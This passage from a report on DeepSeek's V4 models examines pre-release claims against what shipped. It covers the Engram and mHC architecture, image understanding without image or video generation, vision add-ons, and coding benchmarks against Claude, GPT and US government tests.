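the numbers 10 and 2 become 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12, and neither number can exceed the larger of the old ones. Multiplying two such grids gives another grid of the same kind, so the guarantee holds however many layers there are. V4's software produces the grids by making all the numbers positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. After optimisation, mHC lengthened the relevant stage of training by 6.7 per cent.

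The prediction was right. mHC makes deep models easier to train, but it has no direct connection with the context window because it doesn't reduce the number of tokens to compare or store.

Engram is a look-up table for short phrases. A model normally uses several layers to combine the tokens of "Bay of Biscay" and identify what they refer to. With Engram, the software converts the last few tokens by a fixed formula into row numbers in a very large table and fetches the lists of numbers stored there. The model learns the contents of the table during training, along with a gate that controls how much of the result to use in the current context. A row number depends only on the tokens, so the software can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI chips.

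Some writers expected Engram to make a million-token window practical. Digital Applied, a company that sells search-engine audits, wrote that Engram's memory would let a million tokens need "roughly the same compute as 128K" in *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a guide published three days after the chatbot's window grew. This confuses two kinds of memory. Engram's table holds what the model learned in training and is the same for every user, so it can't replace the KV cache, which holds the document that a particular user has just supplied. The guide was right about the window but wrong about the mechanism, which suggests that Digital Applied had seen the chatbot and the research papers but had no information about V4's design.

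DeepSeek's V4 report mentions the Engram paper only under future work, as an example of "more sparse embedding modules" that the company wanted to explore. Five months later, V4.1-Flash included it. According to DeepSeek's technical report on that model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it has two Engram modules, one in the second layer and one in the fifteenth. Each looks up the last two, three and four tokens, and uses eight separate tables for each of those lengths, so that two phrases that happen to share a row in one table will rarely share one in all eight. The published dimensions account for the modules' size:

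2 modules × 3 lengths × 8 tables × 16 million rows × 256 numbers ≈ 197 billion parameters

DeepSeek counts 196 billion of V4.1-Flash's parameters separately from the 552 billion in the rest of the model. The total is about 748 billion.

Even in V4.1-Flash, the savings on long contexts come from changes to attention and the cache rather than from Engram. The model uses a revised form of CSA throughout and no HCA. Some of its layers share one cache, and some also reuse an earlier layer's selection of entries. DeepSeek also stores the main cache entries at four bits per number. The long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is a quarter of the size of V4-Flash's. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, so a million tokens would have taken nearly 390 gigabytes. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million increases V4.1-Flash's computation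 for each new token by only about a quarter.

In V4's report, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model's architecture was "relatively complex" and promised a simpler one. DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash on 10 September and announced that from 14 September requests for V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. On that schedule, DeepSeek's own API used V4's alternating layers of CSA and HCA for less than five months, although anyone who downloaded the weights can keep using them.

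## Text, image and video generation

As of early December 2026, no V4 model generates images or video. The preview handled only text, and DeepSeek added image input in August.

### The claim

According to PYMNTS, two people told the Financial Times in February that V4 was a "multimodal" model with "picture, video and text-generating functions". This wording refers to generating pictures and video, not understanding them.

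The claim was plausible because DeepSeek had built image generators before. It published Janus in October 2024 and a stronger version, Janus-Pro, on 27 January 2025. Janus-Pro can describe pictures and generate them from written prompts, though only at 384 by 384 pixels. Its larger version has 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of V3's total. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture matches the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt, DeepSeek reported a score of 80 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for OpenAI's DALL-E 3. OpenAI and Google also had chatbots that produced images by then, so a new flagship without this ability might have looked dated. The claim about video had no precedent, because DeepSeek had not released a video generator.

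Other sites soon made the claim stronger. On 28 February, Taibo wrote in *It is reported that DeepSeek will release a V4 multimodal model* (2026) that V4 "natively supports" generating text, images and video. The word "natively" does not appear in PYMNTS's summary. Cheng, in *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*, an article adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, defines native multimodality as training a model on images, text and other data together. A chatbot without such training can still offer pictures by passing the user's prompt to a separate image generator. Skila's *DeepSeek-V4* attributed both image and video generation and the trillion-parameter figure to a single model, and Noqta added sound to the reported capabilities.

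### Text only on release day

DeepSeek's model card lists V4's modalities as "Text" and the three reasoning settings. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter post about the launch, reported that the preview did not support images, audio or video as either input or output.

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, has one sentence on the subject, near the end of its section on future work: "We are also working on incorporating multimodal capabilities to our models." It gives no date and does not mention generation, and "our models" could also mean V4's successors.

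BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Vision Mode* nevertheless attributes a three-stage roadmap to the same section. It says the last stage, between late 2026 and early 2027, will include image generation and probably a model named V5. DeepSeek's section gives no stages or dates, doesn't mention V5, and doesn't promise an image generator.

### Image input from April to October

Within days of the preview, DeepSeek began testing a chatbot mode that could recognise images but not generate them. Blockport's *DeepSeek adds image and video mode; V4 runs on four chips* reports that a small group of users had it on the website and in the app, citing Chen Xiaokang, who leads DeepSeek's multimodal team. Chen was also the first author of the Janus-Pro paper, so DeepSeek still had someone who knew how to build an image generator.

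Blockport wrote that the mode could also process video. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek rolls out image recognition feature ahead of V4.1 update* (2026), published on 9 May, described the mode as "strictly limited to pure visual understanding" and unable to generate images or analyze video. CnTechPost's account is more credible because it was written after wider testing, and because the vision model that DeepSeek released in August accepted only image files. CnTechPost also reported that the model misidentified recent electronic products, since its knowledge ended in 2025, and that it could reason for a long time about an optical illusion and then give a wrong or uncertain answer.

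Programmers could send images with text from 21 August, when DeepSeek added the experimental V4-Flash-Vision-Exp to its API. The model can describe photos, read text in screenshots and analyse charts. Caixin's *DeepSeek Enters the Multimodal AI Race with Experimental Vision Model* (2026) called it a "visual-understanding model". DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence on 31 August (杨, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp 模型开源*, 2026).

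On 10 September, twenty days after launching the model, DeepSeek retired it from the API in favour of V4.1-Flash, which has "native visual understanding". DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has the label "Image-Text-to-Text", which means the model takes in images and text and produces text. The October update improved visual understanding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026), but it changed only the parameter values and not the architecture, so it could not have added image output.

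DeepSeek's products can now generate speech. In September, some users of the app could talk with the chatbot and choose from four voices, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek begins limited test of AI voice interaction with four voice profiles* (2026). On 13 November, DeepSeek (2026) gave programmers access to speech recognition, speech synthesis and a tool for reading text in images. These services are separate from the language model, so they don't make Noqta's claim about V4 correct. The same release lets V4.1-Flash search the web for pictures, which a casual user could mistake for generating them.

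DeepSeek's list of announcements contains no image or video generator. The list is weak evidence on its own, because it also omits Janus and Janus-Pro, which can generate images. The model card and published files are enough to determine whether the V4 models themselves generate images or video.

### How a text model learns to read images

DeepSeek made V4-Flash-Vision-Exp by adding a small component to its already trained V4-Flash. *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives its dimensions. An image passes through three parts.

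1. **The vision encoder** divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and turns each into a list of numbers. Its 32 layers use attention to let the patches exchange information, so that a patch of grey can become part of an elephant rather than part of a road. Each patch ends up as 1,024 numbers.

2. **The aligner**, which has two layers, converts these lists into the format that V4-Flash uses for text tokens, which is a list of 4,096 numbers for each.

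3. **The language model** receives the converted lists in the place where the picture occurs in the conversation. It processes them along with the text tokens and writes its answer in the usual way.

The encoder and the aligner together have about half a billion parameters, less than 0.2 per cent of V4-Flash's 284 billion. DeepSeek bills each picture as at most 384 tokens, equivalent to about 290 English words. If the language model also receives no more than 384 lists per picture, there is little room for the detail in a screenshot full of small print.

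Training works much as it does for text. Suppose an example consists of a photo of a bus, the question "What colour is the bus?" and the answer "red". At first the language model can't use the aligner's output, so it gives "red" a low probability. Training changes the aligner's parameters to raise that probability. After many examples, the aligner produces lists the language model can use because they resemble the ones it already associates with red things and buses.

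Outside developers showed how little training is strictly necessary. WebBrain, which makes AI agents that operate web browsers, wanted V4-Flash to see web pages. In WebBrain's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4*, the developers describe attaching MoonViT, the vision encoder from Moonshot AI's Kimi models. They kept both the language model and the encoder fixed and trained only the connection between them, which takes four neighbouring patches at a time (4,608 numbers in all) and outputs 4,096. Its size fits a design with two grids of numbers:

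4,608 × 4,608 + 4,608 × 4,096 ≈ 40.1 million parameters

WebBrain also had to solve a problem specific to V4. The model's first few layers use a fixed formula, not a router, to choose experts based on each token's number in the vocabulary. Pieces of a picture have no such number, so WebBrain gave the image positions substitute numbers from a set of 64. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to treat image tokens separately. According to vLLM's guide to that model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the router applies a different correction to image tokens so that pictures and text don't compete for the same experts.

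Simply attaching visual modules to a language model gives it only a modest ability to interpret images. Another outside version, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 Vision*, scored 54.6 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 58.6. The developers call their version a starting point and warn that it can be unreliable at locating details and reading very small text. DeepSeek, by contrast, continued training its own model after adding the visual modules.

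### Results against Opus 4.8

DeepSeek wrote in its announcement that V4-Flash-Vision-Exp came "close to Opus-4.8" on multimodal agent tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 in May. The table combines figures from DeepSeek's model card with those in TNW's *DeepSeek launches an experimental multimodal model to rival Anthropic*, which gives only the margin for ZeroBench.

| Test | Includes images | Vision-Exp | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
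|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | no | 59.3 | 58.0 | +1.3 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | no | 75.9 | 76.2 | −0.3 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | no | 83.9 | 85.0 | −1.1 |
| AutomationBench | no | 25.7 | 27.2 | −1.5 |
| Cybergym | no | 75.3 | 78.3 | −3.0 |
| DSBench-Hard | no | 63.6 | 71.7 | −8.1 |
| NL2Repo | no | 57.7 | 69.7 | −12.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | yes | 27.3 | 25.7 | +1.6 |
| ZeroBench | yes | – | – | +1.0 |
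| Chartography | yes | 64.3 | 65.0 | −0.7 |
| ApexBench | yes | 36.5 | 39.4 | −2.9 |

DeepSeek's statement was about tasks with images, and "close" is a fair description of the results there. Its model won two of those tests and lost two, with an average difference of a quarter of a point. TNW stresses that the model won only three of all eleven tests, but the large losses were on text tasks, especially NL2Repo, which requires building an entire software project.

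DeepSeek's other comparison overstates the improvement. DeepSeek claims "a major leap over V4-Flash" on multimodal tasks, and the ApexBench score rose from 26.2 to 36.5. But V4-Flash can't process images and, according to a DeepSeek footnote that TNW quotes, "ignores multimodal elements contained therein". Part of the gain therefore comes from comparing a model that can see the images in a question with one that can't.

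The vision model also beat V4-Flash on six of the seven text tests, by up to 5.6 points, and lost only on Cybergym, a security test, by 1.4 points. The gains more likely came from the extra training than from the addition of vision. Still, the results show that DeepSeek could add vision without making the model noticeably worse at text, a risk developers have good reason to worry about.

DeepSeek ran its own models in these tests with its own software. It compared them with an older Claude Opus model that customers could still use, and left out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier.

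### Why generation needs different machinery

The vision encoder and aligner only handle image input. The model's last layer assigns a probability to each entry in a vocabulary of text tokens, none of which represents part of an image. 杨's list of the components DeepSeek published with Vision-Exp includes an image encoder and aligner, but nothing that turns the model's output into pixels.

(V4 can write code that draws something. If a user asks for a fox, the model can produce instructions for circles and curves, and a browser will display them. This is still text generation, and it yields diagrams and cartoons rather than photographs or film.)

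One way to build a real image generator is to give the model a vocabulary for pictures. Janus-Pro does this. A separate program learns to compress an image into a grid of 24 by 24 codes, each chosen from 16,384 small visual patterns. The language model learns to predict the codes from the prompt, one after another:

24 × 24 = 576 codes per picture

A decoder then converts the codes into pixels. To generate output this way, a text model would need new entries in its output vocabulary, a trained decoder and extensive training in predicting which patterns belong together.

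The other common method is diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a network learns to estimate the noise:

noisy value = a · original value + b · noise

The numbers *a* and *b* determine how strong the noise is. Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.8, the noise is −0.5, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6. The noisy value is 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −0.5, the software can recover the original value, because (0.34 + 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.8. To create a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the prompt to guide its estimates. A model like V4, which writes one token at a time, has no equivalent procedure.

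Understanding and generating images also require different information, so a model with a good vision module may still lack much of what it needs to generate images. A model can answer a question about the colour of a bus without keeping the texture of the road, but a generator has to produce a texture. DeepSeek therefore gave Janus separate encoders for the two tasks.

Video multiplies the work. On the day DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash, two Chinese competitors released video generators, as Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reported in the Global Times. One was ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. The other, MiniMax's H3, makes clips with sound that last up to 15 seconds at "2K" resolution. At 24 frames per second and 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, such a clip contains:

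15 × 24 × 2,560 × 1,440 ≈ 1.3 billion pixels

Video generators work on compressed video, but they still have to keep a face or a moving car consistent across 360 frames. Learning to do this takes large collections of video and a separate training process. Adding image reading to V4-Flash was a small job by comparison, so DeepSeek could do it four months after the preview, but it could not have added video generation in the same way.

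### Explanations for the missing generation

Neither DeepSeek nor the Financial Times' sources have publicly explained the difference between the claim and the release.

DeepSeek may have intended to include the feature and then postponed it. Chinese reporting supports this for multimodality in general. Liao's *Inside DeepSeek’s Industrial Turn* summarises a 36Kr article on why DeepSeek held back on multimodal abilities in V4. According to the article, images, video and sound each need their own data, evaluation and training systems, and DeepSeek was short of both computing power and money, so it concentrated on language, reasoning and long contexts. This is 36Kr's analysis, not a statement from DeepSeek, but it is consistent with the company's search for outside investors that spring.

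According to Cheng's article, pictures and text compete for the same parameters when a model learns from both. A researcher told 36Kr that the resources needed for a unified model "definitely amount to more than one plus one". In Moonshot AI's experiments with Kimi K2.5, introducing images in the middle of training or later made the model worse at text at first, and it recovered only gradually. With the total number of tokens fixed, starting early with a small share of images generally worked better. For Kimi K3, Moonshot mixed images and text throughout about 15 trillion tokens of training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its 104 billion active parameters are eight times as many as V4-Flash's.

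A cheaper arrangement connects a text model to a separate model that describes images for it. One researcher described this to 36Kr as a "blind" language model with a smaller "sidekick" that can see. This is enough for many routine jobs, but the descriptions leave out some visual detail. This affects agents most, because they have to look at a screen repeatedly.

According to Cheng, Liang Wenfeng has said that training AI effectively does not require multimodality, but that developers will eventually have to add it. Those views fit a decision to add it later. An industry source told 36Kr that such choices "may come down to just a few people, or simply the boss".

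Postponement explains the lack of image input in April very well, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lack of image and video generation. The costs that 36Kr describes are mainly those of training a model to interpret images, and neither article mentions a cancelled plan to have V4 generate images or video. The timing also fits poorly, because the test model in DeepSeek's chatbot could not interpret images in February, two weeks before the Financial Times article. If V4 had been natively multimodal at that point, DeepSeek would probably have tested a version that could. The company may have dropped native generation much earlier, in which case the newspaper's sources were repeating an old plan, or it may have removed a separate add-on at the last minute.

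The sources may instead have been describing a separate model. Janus was separate from V3, and MiniMax and ByteDance also released their video generators as separate models. Someone who saw a demonstration in a chat window could easily have credited V4 with pictures that another program made. Chen's presence shows that DeepSeek had the expertise to build such a model. But more than nine months after the article, DeepSeek has not released one, and no known report describes one in development.

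The simplest explanation is a misunderstanding. DeepSeek's multimodal team had image recognition ready for users within days of the preview, so it must have been working on it in the weeks before. An insider could truthfully have told a reporter that V4 would be multimodal, and the remark could have been misunderstood to mean that the model would generate images and video. But the Financial Times had two sources and its report was quite specific, and newspapers that cover technology closely usually know the difference between reading an image and generating one.

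The evidence best fits a misunderstanding combined with a postponement. DeepSeek's report confirms that the company was working on multimodal abilities. The chatbot test and the August model show that this work produced image understanding, a few months too late for V4. Nothing DeepSeek has published since the article mentions a V4 that generates pictures or video. An account from someone who worked on the model could still change this assessment.

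## Strong coding

V4 was strong at coding at release. On contest problems, it beat the Claude and GPT models DeepSeek compared it with. On practical software work, it was close to Claude and mostly behind GPT by DeepSeek's own figures, but well behind both in US government tests.

### The January claim

In January, The Information reported that V4 might beat Claude and GPT models at coding, based on DeepSeek's internal tests. The claim circulated without a test name, a score or a version number. At the time, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.5, from November, and OpenAI's was GPT-5.2, from December. By 24 April, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. V4 could therefore have been better than Claude in January but not at its release, even if V4 itself had not changed.

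Websites also published scores for V4 that they called leaked. None of them showed who had run the tests, so the scores were no better supported than the claim of a trillion parameters. One score was above 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and DeepSeek later published 80.6 per cent for V4-Pro. The leaked score was correct but easy to guess, because Anthropic had reported 80.9 per cent for Opus 4.5, and anyone who had read that V4 might beat Claude could have written "above 80" without seeing any results.

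### What the tests measure

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a user's report, for example that a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and has to fix the bug. Tests that the model hasn't seen then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers other programming languages. The weakness of SWE-bench Verified is that the bugs and the programmers' fixes are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

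LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, such as finding the shortest route through a grid under an added constraint. The model writes one short program that must give the right output for a set of test inputs. Every problem has a date, so testers can leave out those published before a model's training cutoff.

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates participants much as chess federations rate players. DeepSeek estimated V4's rating from past contests rather than entering it in live ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company took 114 problems from 14 top-division contests held between May and November 2025 and had the model write 32 solutions to each. It then picked ten of the 32 at random and submitted them in random order to tests written by experts. For each problem it solved, the model got the median score of the people who had solved that problem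 after the same number of failed attempts. DeepSeek used the model's total score in each contest to work out where it would have placed, and calculated the rating from those placings.

Terminal-Bench tasks are closer to a system administrator's work. The model runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step, and at the end a program checks whether the task is done. Toolathlon and MCPAtlas test whether a model can use a wide range of outside tools.

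The repair and command-line tests require a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. DeepSeek's harness for V4 had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and allowed up to 500 steps per task. A better harness can raise a model's score, so small differences between scores from different testers mean little.

### V4-Pro against Claude, GPT and Gemini

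DeepSeek published these scores with the preview. All are percentages except the Codeforces ratings. V4-Pro ran in Think Max, and its American competitors ran at high or maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| Codeforces | 3206 | – | 3168 | 3052 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 | 80.2 |
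| SWE-bench Pro | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.2 | 77.5 | – | – | 76.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| MCPAtlas | 73.6 | 73.8 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 66.6 |
| Toolathlon | 51.8 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 50.0 |

V4-Pro came first in both contest tests. DeepSeek writes that an open model had never before matched a closed one in coding competitions, and that V4-Pro's rating would put it 23rd among human participants. Its lead over GPT-5.4 was small, though. In rating systems of this kind, a difference of *d* points gives the higher-rated side this chance of finishing ahead:

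chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For 38 points that is about 55 per cent.

On SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro was 0.2 points behind Opus 4.6, which is one task in 500. The gaps were a little wider on the two harder repair tests. V4-Pro trailed Opus on both, and it trailed GPT-5.4 on the only one for which DeepSeek gives an OpenAI score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, V4-Pro beat Opus by 2.5 points but trailed GPT-5.4 by more than seven. Some tasks in that benchmark have faulty set-ups, and V4-Pro scored about 72 on a corrected subset.

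In its announcement, DeepSeek claimed the best results of any open model in "Agentic Coding". Its own table only partly supports this, because Kimi K2.6 scored higher on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. DeepSeek was more modest in the technical report, where it called V4-Pro comparable to Kimi and to GLM-5.1, another Chinese open model, and acknowledged that all three lag behind the closed models as coding agents.

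The contest results also depended heavily on the reasoning setting. V4-Pro scored 56.8 per cent on LiveCodeBench in Non-think, 89.8 in Think High and 93.5 in Think Max. Its Codeforces rating in Think High was 2919, about 250 points below GPT-5.4's. The setting mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, where V4-Pro scored 73.6 per cent in Non-think, seven points less than in Think Max. In a contest, the model has to get the whole program right on the first try. An agent can run the program, read the error message and try again, which probably makes up for some of the missing reasoning.

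V4-Flash did surprisingly well on the easier tests. In Think Max mode, it scored 91.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench and 79.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, within two points of V4-Pro on each, but it was 11 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

### DeepSeek's own engineering work

DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro on its own engineers' work, including adding features, fixing bugs, refactoring code and diagnosing faults. It collected about 200 difficult tasks from more than 50 engineers and kept 30 after checking their quality. Each task came with the original code, a working environment and a human-written scoring guide.

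| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Tasks out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 14 |
| V4-Pro, Think Max | 67 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 73 | 22 |

The strongest outside model in the comparison passed 80 per cent. With 30 tasks, a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so V4-Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was the current Claude model in January, and this is the kind of internal DeepSeek test that The Information's sources described. So if V4 had clearly beaten Claude at everyday programming in January, the lead should have appeared in this table. The table includes no OpenAI model.

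DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers, who all used V4-Pro for coding in their daily work, whether it was ready to be their main coding model. About 52 per cent said yes, 39 per cent leaned towards yes and fewer than 9 per cent said no. Respondents complained that the model made trivial mistakes, misread vague requests and sometimes overthought. Employees tend to be lenient when rating their own employer's product, but these complaints are specific enough to be useful.

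### Independent tests

The most detailed outside evaluation came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models. It published its results on 1 May. CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. These are its results on software and security, in per cent:

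| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 | 32 |

In PortBench, CAISI's own test, the model has to rebuild a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI has not published the tasks, so no developer could have trained on them. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 hard security puzzles, and CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score from a subset of them.

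V4-Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public repair test and by 16 on the secret one, PortBench. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek had prepared V4 better for familiar kinds of test than for unfamiliar work, whether or not the model had seen any actual answers. PortBench may also require a different skill. Nobody outside CAISI can determine the reason while the tasks stay secret.

CAISI says its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other people's, partly because it limits how many tokens a model may use. But Opus 4.6 scored less than two points below its figure in DeepSeek's table, while V4-Pro scored more than six points below. Perhaps V4-Pro needed longer attempts than CAISI's token limit allowed.

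CAISI combined nine tests from five fields, including mathematics and science, into one measure of ability. It treats models like students and tasks like exam questions, and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving the task. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

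From this scale CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months. CAISI's conclusions call for some caution because it works for a government that sees DeepSeek as a competitor, but it committed to the set of tests before seeing the results, and it also reported findings in V4's favour. V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, and it cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs.

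DeepSeek's report included ratings from GDPval-AA, a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. V4-Pro scored 1554, behind Opus 4.6 at 1619 and GPT-5.4 at 1674. The test isn't mainly about programming, but this ranking is consistent with CAISI's finding that V4-Pro was weaker at long practical tasks than its contest results suggested.

### Strong, but ahead only in contests

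Reports that V4 would be strong at coding were correct. Every tester ranked V4-Pro at or near the top of the open models, and CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

The claim that V4 was "better than Claude and GPT" at coding holds only for contest problems. DeepSeek's technical report lists its Codeforces test as an "Internal Benchmark", and V4-Pro came first on it. If the employees were looking at that test or a similar one in January, The Information's sources may have accurately described a result that is weak evidence of how well the model repairs software. Readers who took "coding" to mean a programmer's ordinary job would then have expected too much. This is a guess, because neither DeepSeek nor the sources have identified the tests.

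Some guides kept the broader claim after the release. In *DeepSeek V4 Is Here* (2026), Codersera told developers that V4's scores "rival or beat" those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on coding tasks. It is fair to say that V4 rivals those models, but the claim that it beats them should be limited to contest coding.

### The official V4-Pro

The 13 August version was a much better coding agent than the preview, though about the same size. The table, from NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), gives DeepSeek's figures in per cent. DSBench-Hard is DeepSeek's own set of difficult programming problems.

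| Test | V4-Pro preview | V4-Pro-0813 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE | 12.8 | 62.7 | 58.0 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| NL2Repo | 38.5 | 61.5 | 69.7 | – | – |
| Cybergym | 52.7 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 55.9 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| AutomationBench | 12.8 | 31.8 | 27.2 | 29.1 | 30.8 |
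| DSBench-Hard | 31.1 | 67.2 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 63.0 |

In April, the V4 preview appeared to match Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. By August, DeepSeek's own table showed the preview solving only 12.8 per cent of tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, while Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released only a month after the preview, solved more than half. This supports CAISI's less favourable assessment of the preview, especially since DeepSeek had no reason to understate V4's performance.

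DeepSeek described the August model as "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available". That was true against Opus 4.8: V4-Pro-0813 scored higher on four of these seven tests and trailed clearly only on NL2Repo and DSBench-Hard. Fable 5 scored higher than V4-Pro-0813 on four of the six tests for which DeepSeek gives both scores, mostly by small margins. DeepSeek left out the newer Opus 5 and every OpenAI model, so the table can't show that V4 had overtaken GPT.

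DeepSeek got these scores with its own harness and maximum reasoning effort. Outside results for the August model are scarcer. The cloud company DigitalOcean reports that the model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, where the median open model scores 27. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4-Flash-0731, the official version of the smaller model, costs an average of 3 cents per task on the same index, compared with 5 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model of similar ability.

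### V4.1-Flash and the leading models of late 2026

V4.1-Flash overtook V4-Pro within a month. DeepSeek wrote on 10 September that the new model had beaten V4-Pro on performance, speed and cost in tests by several parties. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion active parameters when generating text, a third as many as V4-Pro.

V4.1-Flash was briefly level with the best models on one coding test, DeepSWE v1.1. According to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, DeepSeek reported a score of 74.2 per cent, compared with 74.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ProgramBench, another coding test, V4.1-Flash scored 20.3 and Opus 5 scored 37.0. It also trailed both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

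V4.1-Flash's lead over Opus 5 on DeepSWE depends on the harness. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek tried eight harnesses and used the best result as its headline figure. The model scored 72.6 per cent in DeepSeek's own harness, 69.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 65.6 in OpenAI's Codex. Changing the harness alone moved the score by almost nine points, many times the model's 0.2-point lead over Opus 5. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing the lower scores, since DataNorth notes that most developers don't.

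DeepSeek's comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reports 57.9 per cent for that model and DeepSeek reports 31.2 per cent for V4.1-Flash. Each company ran its own tests, possibly with a different harness, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap. By September, DeepSeek's best released model could match Claude and GPT models on some coding tests but was far behind the newest GPT model on a harder one.

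Outside testers also got lower scores than DeepSeek did. Vals AI (2026), a company that evaluates models, ran V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times and got an average of 74.5 per cent, the second-best result for an open model. It reports this as a gain of 7.5 points over V4-Flash-0731, which implies about 67 per cent for the older model. DeepSeek had reported 82.7. Vals AI tested V4.1-Flash at high rather than maximum effort, which may explain part of the gap.

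DeepSeek's lead is easiest to defend on price. V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours, Franzen reports, and $1.20 at peak times. V4-Pro cost $3.48 at launch. Vals AI found that V4.1-Flash was cheaper per task than V4-Flash-0731 on most agent tests, even though its list prices were two to four times as high, because it used far fewer tokens. For a company that runs coding agents all day, a lower cost per task can matter more than a few points on DeepSWE.

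DeepSeek gave the October update of V4.1-Flash the title "Wish-Driven Programming Made Real", and TechNode lists coding and agent tasks among the improvements. In early November, users began to suspect that a stronger model was already running. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) describes a test by a developer of the agent program LobeHub, using a private set of 50 tasks. The August V4-Pro had passed 24. The model now answering under V4-Pro's name passed 32, the best result of any Chinese model. Both had solved about the same number of tasks at least once, but the newer one was better at solving the same task three times in a row, which matters to anyone who wants to run an agent unattended.

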